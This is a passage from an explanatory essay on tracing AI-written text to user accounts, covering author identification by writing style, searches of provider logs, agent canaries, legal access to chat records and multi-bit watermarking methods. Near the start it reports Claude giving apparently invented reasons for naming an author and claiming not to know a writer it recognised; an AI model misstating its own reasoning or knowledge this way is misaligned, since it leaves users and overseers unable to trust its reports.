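A more radical reply is that anonymity has already weakened, regardless of watermarks. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series and asked who had written it. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

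To rule out the obvious explanations, Piper used a private mode with memory off, had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and ran it again through the API. The result was always the same. Claude also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review and a 15-year-old college application essay. With a fantasy novel, it needed a passage of about 500 words. Its reasons for naming her were often nonsense, and Piper suspects it made them up afterwards.

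Other writers soon reported similar results. Megan McArdle, another columnist, is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) as finding that, to identify her, Claude needed 1,441 words of an abandoned romance novel and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet, but Claude reliably recognised his writing while claiming not to know who he was.

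We can't tell from these reports how often the method works. In a discussion of *Claude knows who you are* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined a thousand people trying the test every week. If it succeeded for ten, those ten would announce the end of anonymity and the other 990 would post nothing. Piper's repeated successes are unlikely to be luck, but they are weak evidence that the method works on other writers. A reader of her article suggested that Claude's training data may have included earlier occasions on which Piper asked chatbots to guess an author, which would make her a good guess whenever someone tries the test. Running the test on a friend's computer can't rule that out, because the model would have learned the association in training.

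When Piper gave Claude passages by friends who publish little under their own names, it could not identify them. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members, including Piper. It attributed a second friend's writing to a different friend. Piper concludes that people without much signed writing on the public internet are safe for now, though she expects the amount of text needed to fall. Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the alarm is overblown for people who aren't famous.

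The number of candidates helps explain the difference. If Claude was in effect choosing among 10,000 writers whose style it had learned, it needed about 13 bits to settle on one. Picking out one of a billion chatbot users takes about 30 bits, and most of those users have no known writing sample to compare. An account identifier doesn't need a sample, so it works equally well for a famous columnist and for someone who has never published a word, provided that the text is long enough. An identifier could therefore take away the nurse's anonymity, even though Claude would almost certainly fail to recognise the nurse's writing.

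Anyone with a Claude subscription, including the nurse's employer, can try to guess an author from style, while only the provider could decode a payload. Supporters of identifiers could fairly argue that their method is more controlled, and that a correctly decoded number is better evidence than a guess that may wrongly identify the author's friend. These advantages would matter more if identifiers replaced guessing by style, but adding them would not make such guessing any harder.

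Embedding user identifiers would also interfere with one of the few defences against being identified by writing style. Piper suggests that people who want to stay anonymous will have to write in a style very different from their usual one, or let an AI rewrite everything they publish. Rewriting leaves outsiders much less of the author's own style to recognise, but if the AI provider embeds account identifiers, the rewritten text would contain the author's.

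## The case for using provider records instead

A provider that stores its model's answers can trace a text without embedding an identifier in it. Each stored answer is already linked to an account, so the provider only has to find the answer that matches the text. Song and Shahabi call a complete log of prompts and answers a ledger, and treat it as the ground truth for deciding where a text came from. In their framework, a good watermark lets the provider reach the same decision without the ledger. The case for using provider records instead is that providers usually already have the ledger, or much of it.

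### How the search works

The provider would first search an index of stored answers for an exact match to a distinctive run of words from the suspect text, much as a search engine handles a phrase in quotation marks. If the model has about two bits of entropy per token, the chance of it generating a typical 20-token sentence again is roughly one in a trillion, even from the same prompt. One unedited sentence can therefore be enough to find the record, unless it is a quotation or a stock phrase.

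If someone has edited the text, the provider needs a search that tolerates changes. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests two. One uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. The other, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. With either method, the provider accepts the best match if its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more paraphrases, but also more human writing that happens to resemble something in the database.

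Finally, the investigator reads the account number attached to the record. The record can also include the prompt and the time, and the investigator can compare the stored answer with the suspect text by eye. An investigator who has only a decoded payload has no comparable evidence to inspect.

Krishna and colleagues first built a database of 3,000 answers, each about 300 tokens long, from the open model OPT-13B. They rewrote the answers with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model they had built, at its most aggressive setting, then searched the database for matches. With the threshold set so that 1% of human-written texts would match by mistake, BM25 caught 97.3% of the paraphrases and the search by meaning caught 85.3%. After paraphrasing, a green-list watermark could be detected in only 51.4% of the same model's answers.

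They then tested databases of up to 15 million passages, again at a 1% false positive rate. As the database grew from one million to 15 million passages, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages modelled on Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages modelled on Wikipedia. ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month in 2023, so even 15 million answers would be less than 1% of one month's output. Krishna and colleagues point out that only a provider could run the test on billions of answers.

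These rates also overstate how often the search would find the right account. Krishna and colleagues wanted to know whether a text came from the model, so they counted any best match above the threshold as a success, even if it was the wrong record. If two students ask a chatbot the same essay question, they may get similar answers, and a paraphrase of one student's answer could match the other student's record.

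A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for checking texts in bulk. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for watermarks that applies equally to searches. If 1,000 documents in a million are marked, a detector that catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would flag 900 documents correctly and 999 wrongly. A match is much more likely to be correct when the police bring in a single message they already have reason to suspect.

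### Searching for what the model read

More recent work applies the search to AI agents, programs in which a model acts on its own, such as by browsing websites or answering messages. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised investigator plant a "canary", such as an unusual phrase, in something the agent will read, then ask the provider to search its session logs for the canary within a narrow period. The agent's owner can't remove the canary by disguising what the agent writes, because the canary is in the text the agent read. Chocron and colleagues tested agents that handled messages, used the web or carried out cyber tasks, and could reliably link them to the right session. Word-for-word canaries are enough if the owner isn't trying to evade detection.

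The method seems well suited to the romance scam. A victim who has discovered the fraud could send the bot one more message containing an odd phrase chosen by the police. Even without a canary, the victim's earlier messages have probably passed through the model as prompts, so the provider could search for those. But a canary works only while the agent is still active, so it can't help with an anonymous letter that arrived last month.

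### Abuse that providers have found in their records

Providers already use stored conversations to find abusive customers, often before anyone outside complains. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024, including some that ran scams, covert influence campaigns and hacking operations. Its February 2026 report describes a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men and run by a group probably based in Cambodia.

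Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a case very close to the one Cohen and colleagues imagined. A Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered scammers help with romance fraud and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies. Anthropic banned the associated accounts. The report also describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A watermark would have helped little in that case, because most of the evidence was in the criminal's instructions to Claude, not in text that reached the public.

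As with a reseller, though, the records on the Telegram bot identified only the bot's own accounts, not its thousands of users. An account identifier would also have identified only those accounts.

Providers choose which cases to publish, so we can't use their reports to measure how much abuse they miss. One failure, described by the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, came to light only after a massacre. OpenAI banned an account for violent content in June 2025, but a second account linked to the same person stayed active. On 10 February 2026 that person, aged 18, killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The danger had been visible in stored conversations eight months earlier, but the ban did not keep the user off the service.

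### Warrants and court orders

Investigators have already tried to trace text to an account through the provider. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. A man suspected of running child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some harmless examples, including a prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The Department of Homeland Security asked OpenAI who had entered the prompts. The investigators didn't need the answer, because the man had revealed enough about his life for them to identify him.

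Government requests for chatbot users' data were still rare in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI received 71 requests for user information or content and handed over data from 132 accounts. Since then, chatbot conversations have appeared in more criminal and civil cases. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data".

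Private litigants can obtain the records too. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the provincial government and victims' families filed dozens of lawsuits in California accusing OpenAI of negligence. OpenAI asked the court to seal the shooter's conversations, citing the police investigation and a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. According to Lee, a federal judge ruled against the company, and the logs were due for release on 8 December 2026 with narrow redactions.

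A court can also override a provider's promise to delete. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. The order lasted until late September and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

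### How long the records last

A search can find only what the provider still has. OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days. It keeps most API traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' conversations for up to five years if they allow it to train on them, and applies a 30-day retention period if they refuse. It can keep conversations for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules.

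These retention periods are a problem in the romance scam case. A bot would normally use the API, and a victim may not complain until months after the first message. Unless the provider had already flagged the account, it would have deleted the early messages by then. An embedded identifier would still work, because it is in the victim's copy of the text and the provider needs only its table of accounts to match it to a user.

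Storage cost is a weak reason for deleting so soon. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all of ChatGPT's answers would take up 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds, and that searching a month of them would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Usage has grown enormously since, but so have the providers' data centres. A table of 180 million accounts, at 100 bytes each, would take up only 18 gigabytes. With watermarking, the provider would also have to keep every old key, because Phan and colleagues note that once keys change, the detector must try past ones on older text.

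Song and Shahabi give better reasons not to keep a full log. A leak would expose private conversations, data protection law makes storage burdensome, and some customers pay for zero retention. Krishna and colleagues argued that detecting AI text could justify temporarily refusing a user's deletion request under EU law. This would make the search more complete, but it would take away a choice that many users value. Some rules already encourage or require logging. The EU's voluntary code treats it as a complement to marking text, according to the law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), and China requires providers to keep certain logs for at least six months.

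### Short, edited and copied texts

Records have a clear advantage for short, unedited text. One distinctive sentence can be enough to find an exact match, whereas a 28-bit identifier would have to fit into the same 20 or so tokens. Editing removes much of this advantage. When Krishna and colleagues cut paraphrased passages to 20 tokens, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of them in a database of two million. The share found rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens.

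Searching provider records also works better than watermarking after a single round of paraphrasing. *AliMark* (2026) reports a test of a green-list watermark in 12-sentence passages from a small Gemma model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught every unedited passage, but at most 0.2% after paraphrasing by any of four programs. Krishna and colleagues found a much higher rate of 51.4%, so the result depends heavily on the set-up, but BM25 did much better than the watermark in either test. Both watermark figures are for zero-bit detection, which tests only whether a watermark is present and doesn't identify a user.

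A determined writer can still escape a search. Paraphrasing each text up to five times and keeping the version that matched worst has lowered the detection rate to about half. But choosing that version requires access to the search, which a provider can withhold. Translation may be simpler, since BM25 relies on shared words and would find few between a French text and its English original.

Watermarking works better than searching provider records when a long human text contains a little AI text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000-token passages in which only 25% or 10% of the text came from the model. The search did worse because it compared whole passages, and the human text made each passage less similar to the stored answer. A watermark detector can look for the stretch with the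 strongest signal. A provider could search paragraph by paragraph instead, and Krishna and colleagues report promising early results on mixed text.

Copying is a more serious weakness of records. Song and Shahabi observe that a user can put any text into the log by telling the model to repeat it, even a page of *The Hobbit*. Suppose the nurse writes her complaint by hand, and a colleague who receives it asks a chatbot to fix the commas. A search for the complaint would find the colleague's account, and the investigator would have to read the prompt to see that the colleague had pasted the text in. A watermark largely avoids this mistake, because repeated text has almost no entropy.

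### What each method exposes

Most of what people write to a chatbot never leaves the conversation, so an embedded identifier can't expose it. A stored log contains the whole conversation, including medical questions and drafts that the user decided not to send. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court has not ruled on the claim, but such a review would require OpenAI to keep the conversations.

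The best privacy argument for embedding identifiers is that a provider could delete each conversation as soon as it ended and keep only the table that matches identifiers to accounts. A warrant would then produce a name but no conversations, and a thief who stole the table would learn nothing about what anyone had written.

But a provider that embeds identifiers doesn't have to delete the text. Providers keep conversations to detect abuse, to let users return to old chats and, in some cases, to train models. Anthropic would have had a much harder time finding the Telegram bot if it had deleted everything immediately. A provider that added identifiers would probably keep its records as well, and its users would then face the privacy risks of both.

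As a compromise, the provider could store only a fingerprint of each sentence. It would run the sentence through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that can't easily be reversed, and then delete the sentence. The provider could still find exact matches, because the same sentence always gives the same code. But changing one word would prevent a match, and anyone with access to the codes could still check whether a customer had received a particular sentence.

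Searching provider records can also compromise the privacy of the person requesting the trace. For example, a newspaper trying to trace a leaked document would have to show it to the provider. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark test that avoids this, in which the provider applies its key to scrambled pieces of the text without learning what they are. At a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000, the test detected 99.4% of 200-token watermarked texts, but the watermark is zero-bit, meaning it carries no user identifier.

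Relying on records for individual cases would also allow a much weaker watermark. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that precise tracking drives users to paraphrase their text, which ruins the watermark, and that regulators often need to know only how common AI text is. In the paper's scheme, a key sorts whole answers into green and red. The software always returns a green draft, but returns a red one only with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise discards it and tries again. With ε = 1, that probability is 37%. If half of all possible answers are green, about 73% of the finished ones will be.

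A single green text is very weak evidence about its author, since half of all human texts are green too. But if the model wrote 2,000 of 10,000 texts, the expected number of greens would rise from 5,000 to about 5,460, enough to estimate the model's share. In tests on web text with ε = 1, the typical error was about four percentage points. A regulator could use this method to measure the spread of AI text, and the police could use the provider's records to investigate individual cases.

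### Which method suits which user

People who tell a chatbot private things and publish little of what it writes should prefer an identifier to provider records, provided the company deletes their conversations. Their main risk is that a leak or court order will expose those conversations, and an identifier in text that nobody else sees does them no harm. If the company keeps the conversations anyway, these users gain nothing from the identifier.

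The nurse is better off with records that expire. If she deletes the conversation and waits 30 days before sending her complaint, the provider should have nothing to search, whereas an identifier would stay in the complaint for as long as it circulates. Until the record expires, however, she is more exposed than with an identifier alone, because a court could obtain her notes as well as her name. A preservation order like the one in 2025 could also make the provider keep the record longer without her knowledge. A service that neither stores her text nor marks it with her account would suit her best.

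Scam victims who report the fraud quickly should prefer provider records, since the prompts may reveal the scammer's intentions and other targets. An identifier is more likely to help victims who report it months later. Someone wrongly suspected of writing a text should also prefer records, because a lawyer can examine the prompt and challenge a poor match.

Companies that handle confidential documents often choose zero retention, so a search of the provider's records would not find their text. A separate identifier for each employee would let these companies trace a leaked summary, as in the university example, without the provider keeping a copy of the document.

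## How an account identifier is written into text and read back

A provider that wants to trace text without storing it must encode the account number in the model's choice of words. The simplest way is to use a separate key for each account, but each extra bit in the account number doubles the number of keys to test. Qu and colleagues describe two methods that test every possible number. To read a 32-bit number from a text, one takes more than two hours and the other takes about eight. Researchers have since designed much faster methods, which differ mainly in how much of the number each token carries and how the decoder handles errors.

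### One part of the number in each token

Yoo and colleagues proposed an early fast method in 2023. Before the model generates each token, the software feeds the key and the preceding tokens into a pseudorandom function, as in the green-list scheme. It uses the output to pick one position in the account number, say the third bit, and to split the vocabulary into two halves, list 0 and list 1. It then adds δ to the logits of the tokens on list 1 if the third bit is 1, or on list 0 if the bit is 0. The model then draws a token as usual.

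For each token, the decoder uses the key to recompute the position and the two lists, and records a vote for 0 or 1 at that position depending on which list the token is on. It then sets each bit to the value with more votes.

Suppose the customer with account number 11 (1011 in binary) asks for the opening of a story. The model writes "Rain fell all morning, so we stayed home and read some old letters." To keep the example short, each word is one token, the function uses only the preceding word, and the positions and lists are invented. The decoder skips "Rain" because the word before it was in the prompt.

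| Word | Position in the number | Bit at that position | List the word is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| fell | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| morning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| so | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| we | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| stayed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| home | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| and | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| read | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| some | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| old | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Home" and "old" are on the wrong lists because the bonus makes the favoured words more likely but doesn't force the model to choose one. The votes still give the correct bits. The first bit gets three votes to none for 1, the second three to one for 0, the third three to one for 1, and the fourth a single vote for 1. The decoder reads 1011, and the provider looks up account 11.

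If "read" had been on list 0, the decoder would have returned 1010, which is account 10. An investigator couldn't tell from the number alone that its last bit depended on one word. Yoo and colleagues therefore also calculate a confidence score for each position, based on how lopsided the votes are. The decoder can then return a ranked list of candidate numbers, which they see as a way to narrow an investigation before someone looks more closely.

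Longer numbers leave fewer votes for each bit. With 32 bits in 200 tokens, each bit gets about six votes. If 69% of tokens land on the favoured list, as in the earlier example with δ = 2, a majority of six votes is right about 82% of the time, counting a tie as half. The chance that all 32 bits are right is about 0.2%. The votes are also unevenly distributed. Even if the function assigned 200 tokens to 32 positions uniformly at random, about one text in 18 would have a position with no votes. The votes are more uneven in real text, as Qu and colleagues point out, because tokens that follow the same common word are repeatedly assigned to the same position.

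A larger δ makes each vote more reliable but pushes the model towards less natural words. Yoo and colleagues' method can also divide the vocabulary into four lists so that each token carries two bits, but this too makes the words less natural, because the software favours only a quarter of the vocabulary. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the rule by favouring three of the four lists, and its decoder looks for the list with the fewest tokens. This disturbs the text less but weakens the signal. With 16 bits in 100 tokens, the decoder read about 74% of the bits correctly under the reversed rule, compared with 84% under the original. To compensate, *XMARK* divides the vocabulary several times with different keys and favours only the tokens that are in a favoured list every time, so that each token gives the decoder several pieces of evidence.

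### Repairing wrong bits

A better decoder can correct some mistakes. In a 32-bit version of Qu and colleagues' method, the software splits the account number into four eight-bit segments, calculates two extra segments from them, and embeds all six. Each token carries one segment, whose value determines the green list for that token. The software uses typical word frequencies to divide the tokens evenly among the segments.

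To read a segment, the decoder tries all 256 possible values and keeps the one that gives the most green tokens. Reading six segments takes 1,536 trials, while trying every possible 32-bit number would take 4.3 billion. The decoder reads a 32-bit number in 0.6 seconds.

The two extra segments come from a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code common in storage devices and digital communication. Just as two points determine a straight line, the four original segments determine a polynomial curve. The code records six points on that curve. If the decoder misreads one segment, the other five points still lie on the curve, and no other curve of that type passes through five of the six. The decoder can therefore tell which segment is wrong and restore it.

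When two segments are wrong, the correction usually fails, and the decoder detects the failure. But if the errors are random, in about 1.6% of those cases the six values will be one segment away from a different valid number, and the decoder will change that segment and return someone else's identifier.

In 200-token texts, the method recovered the exact number 97.6% of the time with 20 bits, compared with 49.2% for Yoo and colleagues' method. With 32 bits, the rates were 94.0% and 8.4%. The design by Cohen and colleagues, whose codes also account for users who pool their outputs, reached 27.2%.

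These results may depend on a strong mark. Researchers usually judge a watermark's effect on text quality by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 7 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and a watermark that forces odd word choices raises the figure. Qu and colleagues observed a negligible change, but in *MirrorMark*, Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) measured 32.8 for a 54-bit version of Qu and colleagues' method, compared with 7.3 for unmarked text. The payloads differ, and Qu and colleagues were judging their own method while Jiang and colleagues were testing a competitor's. Still, a gap that large suggests that the method's accuracy can come with considerably lower text quality.

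### Every bit in every token

In the methods above, a token that carries one part of the number gives no evidence about the rest. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) lets every token carry the whole number. For a 32-bit number, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into two groups 32 times, so each candidate word gets 32 digits, each a zero or a one. It then counts how many of these digits match those of the account number and, in the simplest version, adds δ to the word's logit for each match.

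In the example of account 1011, "grey" might have the digits 1010 and "overcast" 0110. "Grey" matches the account number in three places and "overcast" in one, so the software favours "grey". At the next token, every word gets a new row of digits. The decoder recomputes the row for each token that appears in the text, then takes a majority vote in each column. A 300-token text gives 300 weak votes on every bit, whereas the method of Yoo and colleagues would give about nine stronger votes.

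A second version of the encoder keeps a running tally of the votes for each bit and favours the bits that would gain most from another vote. If a bit is ahead by d votes with n tokens to come, and those tokens vote at random, its chance of ending up correct is roughly Φ(d/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 tokens to come, one more vote raises a tied bit's chance from 50% to 54%. A bit that is already 20 votes ahead gains only half a percentage point, so the next token is better used on the tied bit. Because the length of the answer isn't known in advance, the encoder averages the formula over several possible lengths between 200 and 2,000 tokens.

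Gloaguen and colleagues prove that any scheme that assigns each token one part of the number can be converted into one in which every bit influences every token, without losing text quality or decoding power. In their experiments, dividing a 32-bit number into fewer, larger parts improved exact recovery at the same perplexity, though the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The tests used a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to follow instructions, with answers of 250 to 350 tokens. In one set of tests, the encoder with the running tally recovered 40.4% of 32-bit numbers while keeping perplexity at 4 or below, compared with 3.17 for unmarked text. The best rival under that limit was Qu and colleagues' method, at 4.8%. At a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more varied, the new method reached 62.9% with perplexity at 6 or below. The 4.8% is hard to reconcile with Qu and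 colleagues' 94% unless exact recovery depends very heavily on the model and on how much distortion the provider will accept.

### The nearest entry in a secret codebook

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, go back to comparing a text with every possible account number, but make each comparison very cheap. Before generating any text, the software turns each number into a much longer string of bits, called a codeword. For 24-bit numbers and 127-token texts, the formula is

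L = WG ⊕ r

Here W is the account number as a row of 24 bits, G is a secret random table of 24 rows and 127 columns, and r is a secret string of 127 bits. The multiplication records only whether each sum is odd or even, and ⊕ flips each resulting bit wherever r has a 1. Encoding every possible account number produces a codebook of 16.8 million codewords, one per number, which takes up 256 megabytes.

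The encoder writes one bit of the codeword into each token, in order, by favouring one half of the vocabulary for a 0 and the other half for a 1. The decoder records which half each token is in, which gives it a string of 127 bits, some of them wrong. It then searches the codebook for the nearest codeword. If that codeword is too far away, the decoder reports that it has found no valid watermark.

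Two random codewords differ in about 64 of their 127 bits. The closest pair that Janas and colleagues found differed in 35, so the decoder always finds the right codeword when at most 17 bits are wrong. With 200 tokens, it can tolerate 30 wrong bits.

Counting the places where two strings differ works only if they line up. If one token is missing, every later bit moves one place and the comparison fails. This can happen even to an unedited text, because the decoder has to split the text into tokens again and may split it differently. Janas and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of 200-token texts have at least one token that differs after this step. They reduce the problem with a check during generation and recommend measuring Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

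With this distance, Janas and colleagues recovered 99.8% of 24-bit numbers from 200-token texts by Llama 2 7B. That model was not tuned to follow instructions, and such tuning makes a model more certain of its next word. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, the rate fell to 90.6%, and to 61.6% when the text had only 127 tokens. These lower rates are more relevant to a chatbot provider, and they also required a strong mark. Janas and colleagues set δ to 6, which multiplies a favoured word's weight by about 400, and always took the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Perplexity rose, although a language model used as a judge rated marked and unmarked texts about equally.

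Janas and colleagues consider a codebook for 32-bit numbers impractical, since it would take up 64 gigabytes. But 28 bits are enough to cover ChatGPT's 180 million users in the romance-scam example, and that codebook would take up only about 4 gigabytes. A search took 76 milliseconds for 24 bits and 200 tokens, so at 28 bits it would take a little over a second on the same hardware. For longer numbers, they tested a standard error-correcting code that needs no codebook. It recovered 91.1% of 32-bit numbers on Llama 2 7B, but only 39.6% of 24-bit numbers on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2.

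### Leaving the word probabilities unchanged

Each of these methods adds a bonus to some words, which changes what the model tends to write. A payload can also go into the random draw alone, where the zero-bit schemes of Aaronson and SynthID-Text put their watermark. Jiang and colleagues do this by mirroring the keyed random values. In Aaronson's rule, these values lie between 0 and 1, and when words are equally likely, the software picks the one with the highest value. It uses the values as they are to write a 1 and subtracts each from 1 first to write a 0.

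If "overcast" has the value 0.8 and "grey" has 0.3, the software writes a 1 by choosing "overcast", which has the higher value. To write a 0, it subtracts each value from 1, which gives 0.2 and 0.7, and chooses "grey". Subtracting a random value from 1 gives an equally random value, so each word is still chosen half the time, whichever bit the software is writing. The decoder scores the finished text with both the original and the subtracted values and chooses the bit with the higher total.

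Mirroring distinguishes a 0 from a 1 better than using an unrelated set of values for each. Jiang and colleagues calculate the difference for a model that chooses between two tokens. If both tokens are equally likely, the correct bit scores 1.69 per token on average. The wrong bit scores 1 with unrelated values but only 0.31 with mirrored ones, because every token that supports a 1 counts against a 0.

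The number still has more bits than one token can carry, so the software assigns each token to a position in the number that has received few tokens so far. It restarts this count at points that depend on the surrounding words, so an inserted or deleted word affects only a short stretch of text.

In 300-token texts from Llama 2 7B, the decoder read 98.4% of the bits in a 36-bit payload correctly. Perplexity was 7.05, slightly below the 7.28 of unmarked text. When Gloaguen and colleagues rebuilt the method and ran it on their instruction-tuned model with 32 bits, the decoder read only 69.9% of the bits correctly and recovered none of the complete numbers. Their version may be imperfect because they had no official code to work from, but the more likely reason is low entropy, since they used a lower temperature as well as an instruction-tuned model.

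Other schemes that leave the word probabilities unchanged did little better in that test. The best, a version of Gloaguen and colleagues' own method built on SynthID-Text, recovered 0.3% of 32-bit numbers. A provider that wants to keep a chatbot's usual word probabilities and embed a full account number would therefore need much longer answers or a better method.

Several groups are trying to get more information from each token. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also starts from SynthID-Text's tournament and reverses the 0 and 1 scores to switch between bits. Its two-bit version alters the probabilities again, by an amount that grows with the entropy, and its decoder adds up the strength of the evidence instead of counting votes. *PURA* (2026) gives more weight to the tokens where the model had more choice, and uses extra parity bits to repair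 the least reliable ones. Unlike the other decoders here, its decoder has to run a language model over the text to find the tokens where the model had more choice.

The payload can also be lost entirely if two identifiers lead to the same words. An early scheme that left the probabilities unchanged shifted the random values by an amount proportional to the identifier. With 20-bit identifiers, the shifts for neighbouring accounts differ by about a millionth of the full range. Qu and colleagues calculate that two such accounts would receive identical 200-token texts more than 99% of the time, in which case no decoder could distinguish the accounts.

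### Accuracy per bit and exact recovery

Some of the figures above give the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly, and others give the share of texts from which it recovers the whole identifier. If a decoder reads each of 32 independent bits correctly 90% of the time, it recovers the whole identifier about 3% of the time (0.9³²). To recover 95% of identifiers without error correction, it would have to read 99.84% of the bits correctly.

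The difference matters for *HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports 90.01% accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens after paraphrasing. HiMark assigns each token one bit, draws 2,048 candidates from the model's probabilities, and runs a knockout tournament that favours candidates whose keyed scores agree with the bit. It then discards candidates with weak support and lets the model choose among the rest.

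Zhu and colleagues report "extraction accuracy", which could mean the share of correct bits or the share of identifiers recovered exactly. Decoding with the wrong key gave 50.63%, which is what guessing each bit would give, whereas guessing a complete 8-bit number would succeed 0.4% of the time. The 90.01% must therefore be the share of correct bits, which implies that about 3% of identifiers would be recovered exactly.

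That estimate is probably a little low, because errors cluster in low-entropy texts, leaving others nearly error-free. In an experiment with word substitution, Gloaguen and colleagues read up to 89.8% of the bits in a 32-bit payload correctly, but recovered the whole payload at most 6.8% of the time. By either figure, a decoder with 90% accuracy per bit would identify the right account less than 10% of the time.

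Error correction could help, but it takes up bits that could otherwise hold the identifier. One standard code uses 31 bits to carry a 16-bit number and can repair any three errors. If each bit is read correctly 90% of the time, this code would recover about 62% of the numbers. However, 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 accounts.

The table compares the main results, all on unedited text except in the last row. Estimates of exact recovery assume independent errors. Each perplexity is comparable only with the unmarked figure in the same row, because different teams measured perplexity with different models and texts.

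| Method | Model | Payload | Tokens | Correct bits | Exact recovery | Perplexity (unmarked) | Decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 32 bits | 200 | – | 8.4% | – | – |
| Same, tested by Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 36 bits | 300 | 93.5% | about 9% (estimate) | 9.20 (7.28) | – |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 32 bits | 200 | – | 94.0% | – | 0.6 s |
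| Same, tested by Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 54 bits | 300 | 99.3% | – | 32.8 (7.28) | – |
| Janas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 24 bits | 200 | – | 99.8% | – | 0.08 s |
| Janas and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 24 bits | 200 | – | 90.6% | – | 0.08 s |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 32 bits | 250–350 | – | 40.4% | at most 4 (3.17) | 0.07 s |
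| Same, probabilities unchanged | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 32 bits | 250–350 | 79.3% | 0.3% | same on average (3.15) | 0.08 s |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 36 bits | 300 | 98.4% | about 55% (estimate) | 7.05 (7.28) | – |
| Same, tested by Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 32 bits | 250–350 | 69.9% | 0.0% | same on average (3.15) | 0.5 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 bits | 300 | 97.3% | about 42% (estimate) | 5.28 (–) | – |
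| Same, after light paraphrasing | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 bits | 300 | 90.0% | about 3% (estimate) | – | – |

The decoding times from Gloaguen and colleagues are for 16-bit payloads. Zhu and colleagues give 2.4 seconds per text without separating decoding from generation. Decoding is fast enough in all these methods for a provider that receives a few requests a day. Slower generation could be a bigger problem, because it affects every answer. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, the faster versions of their method made an 8-billion-parameter model 2.4 to 2.8 times slower, though they expect the relative slowdown to be smaller for larger models.

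### How sure the decoder is of each bit

Gloaguen and colleagues object that most researchers calculate both measures only on texts known to contain a payload. Most texts a provider might have to examine would not contain one. Because a majority vote always produces an answer, these decoders will read 32 random bits from a human-written page, and the result may be a real customer's number. Tests on marked text cannot show how often that would happen. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes embedding codewords block by block to keep false positives low.

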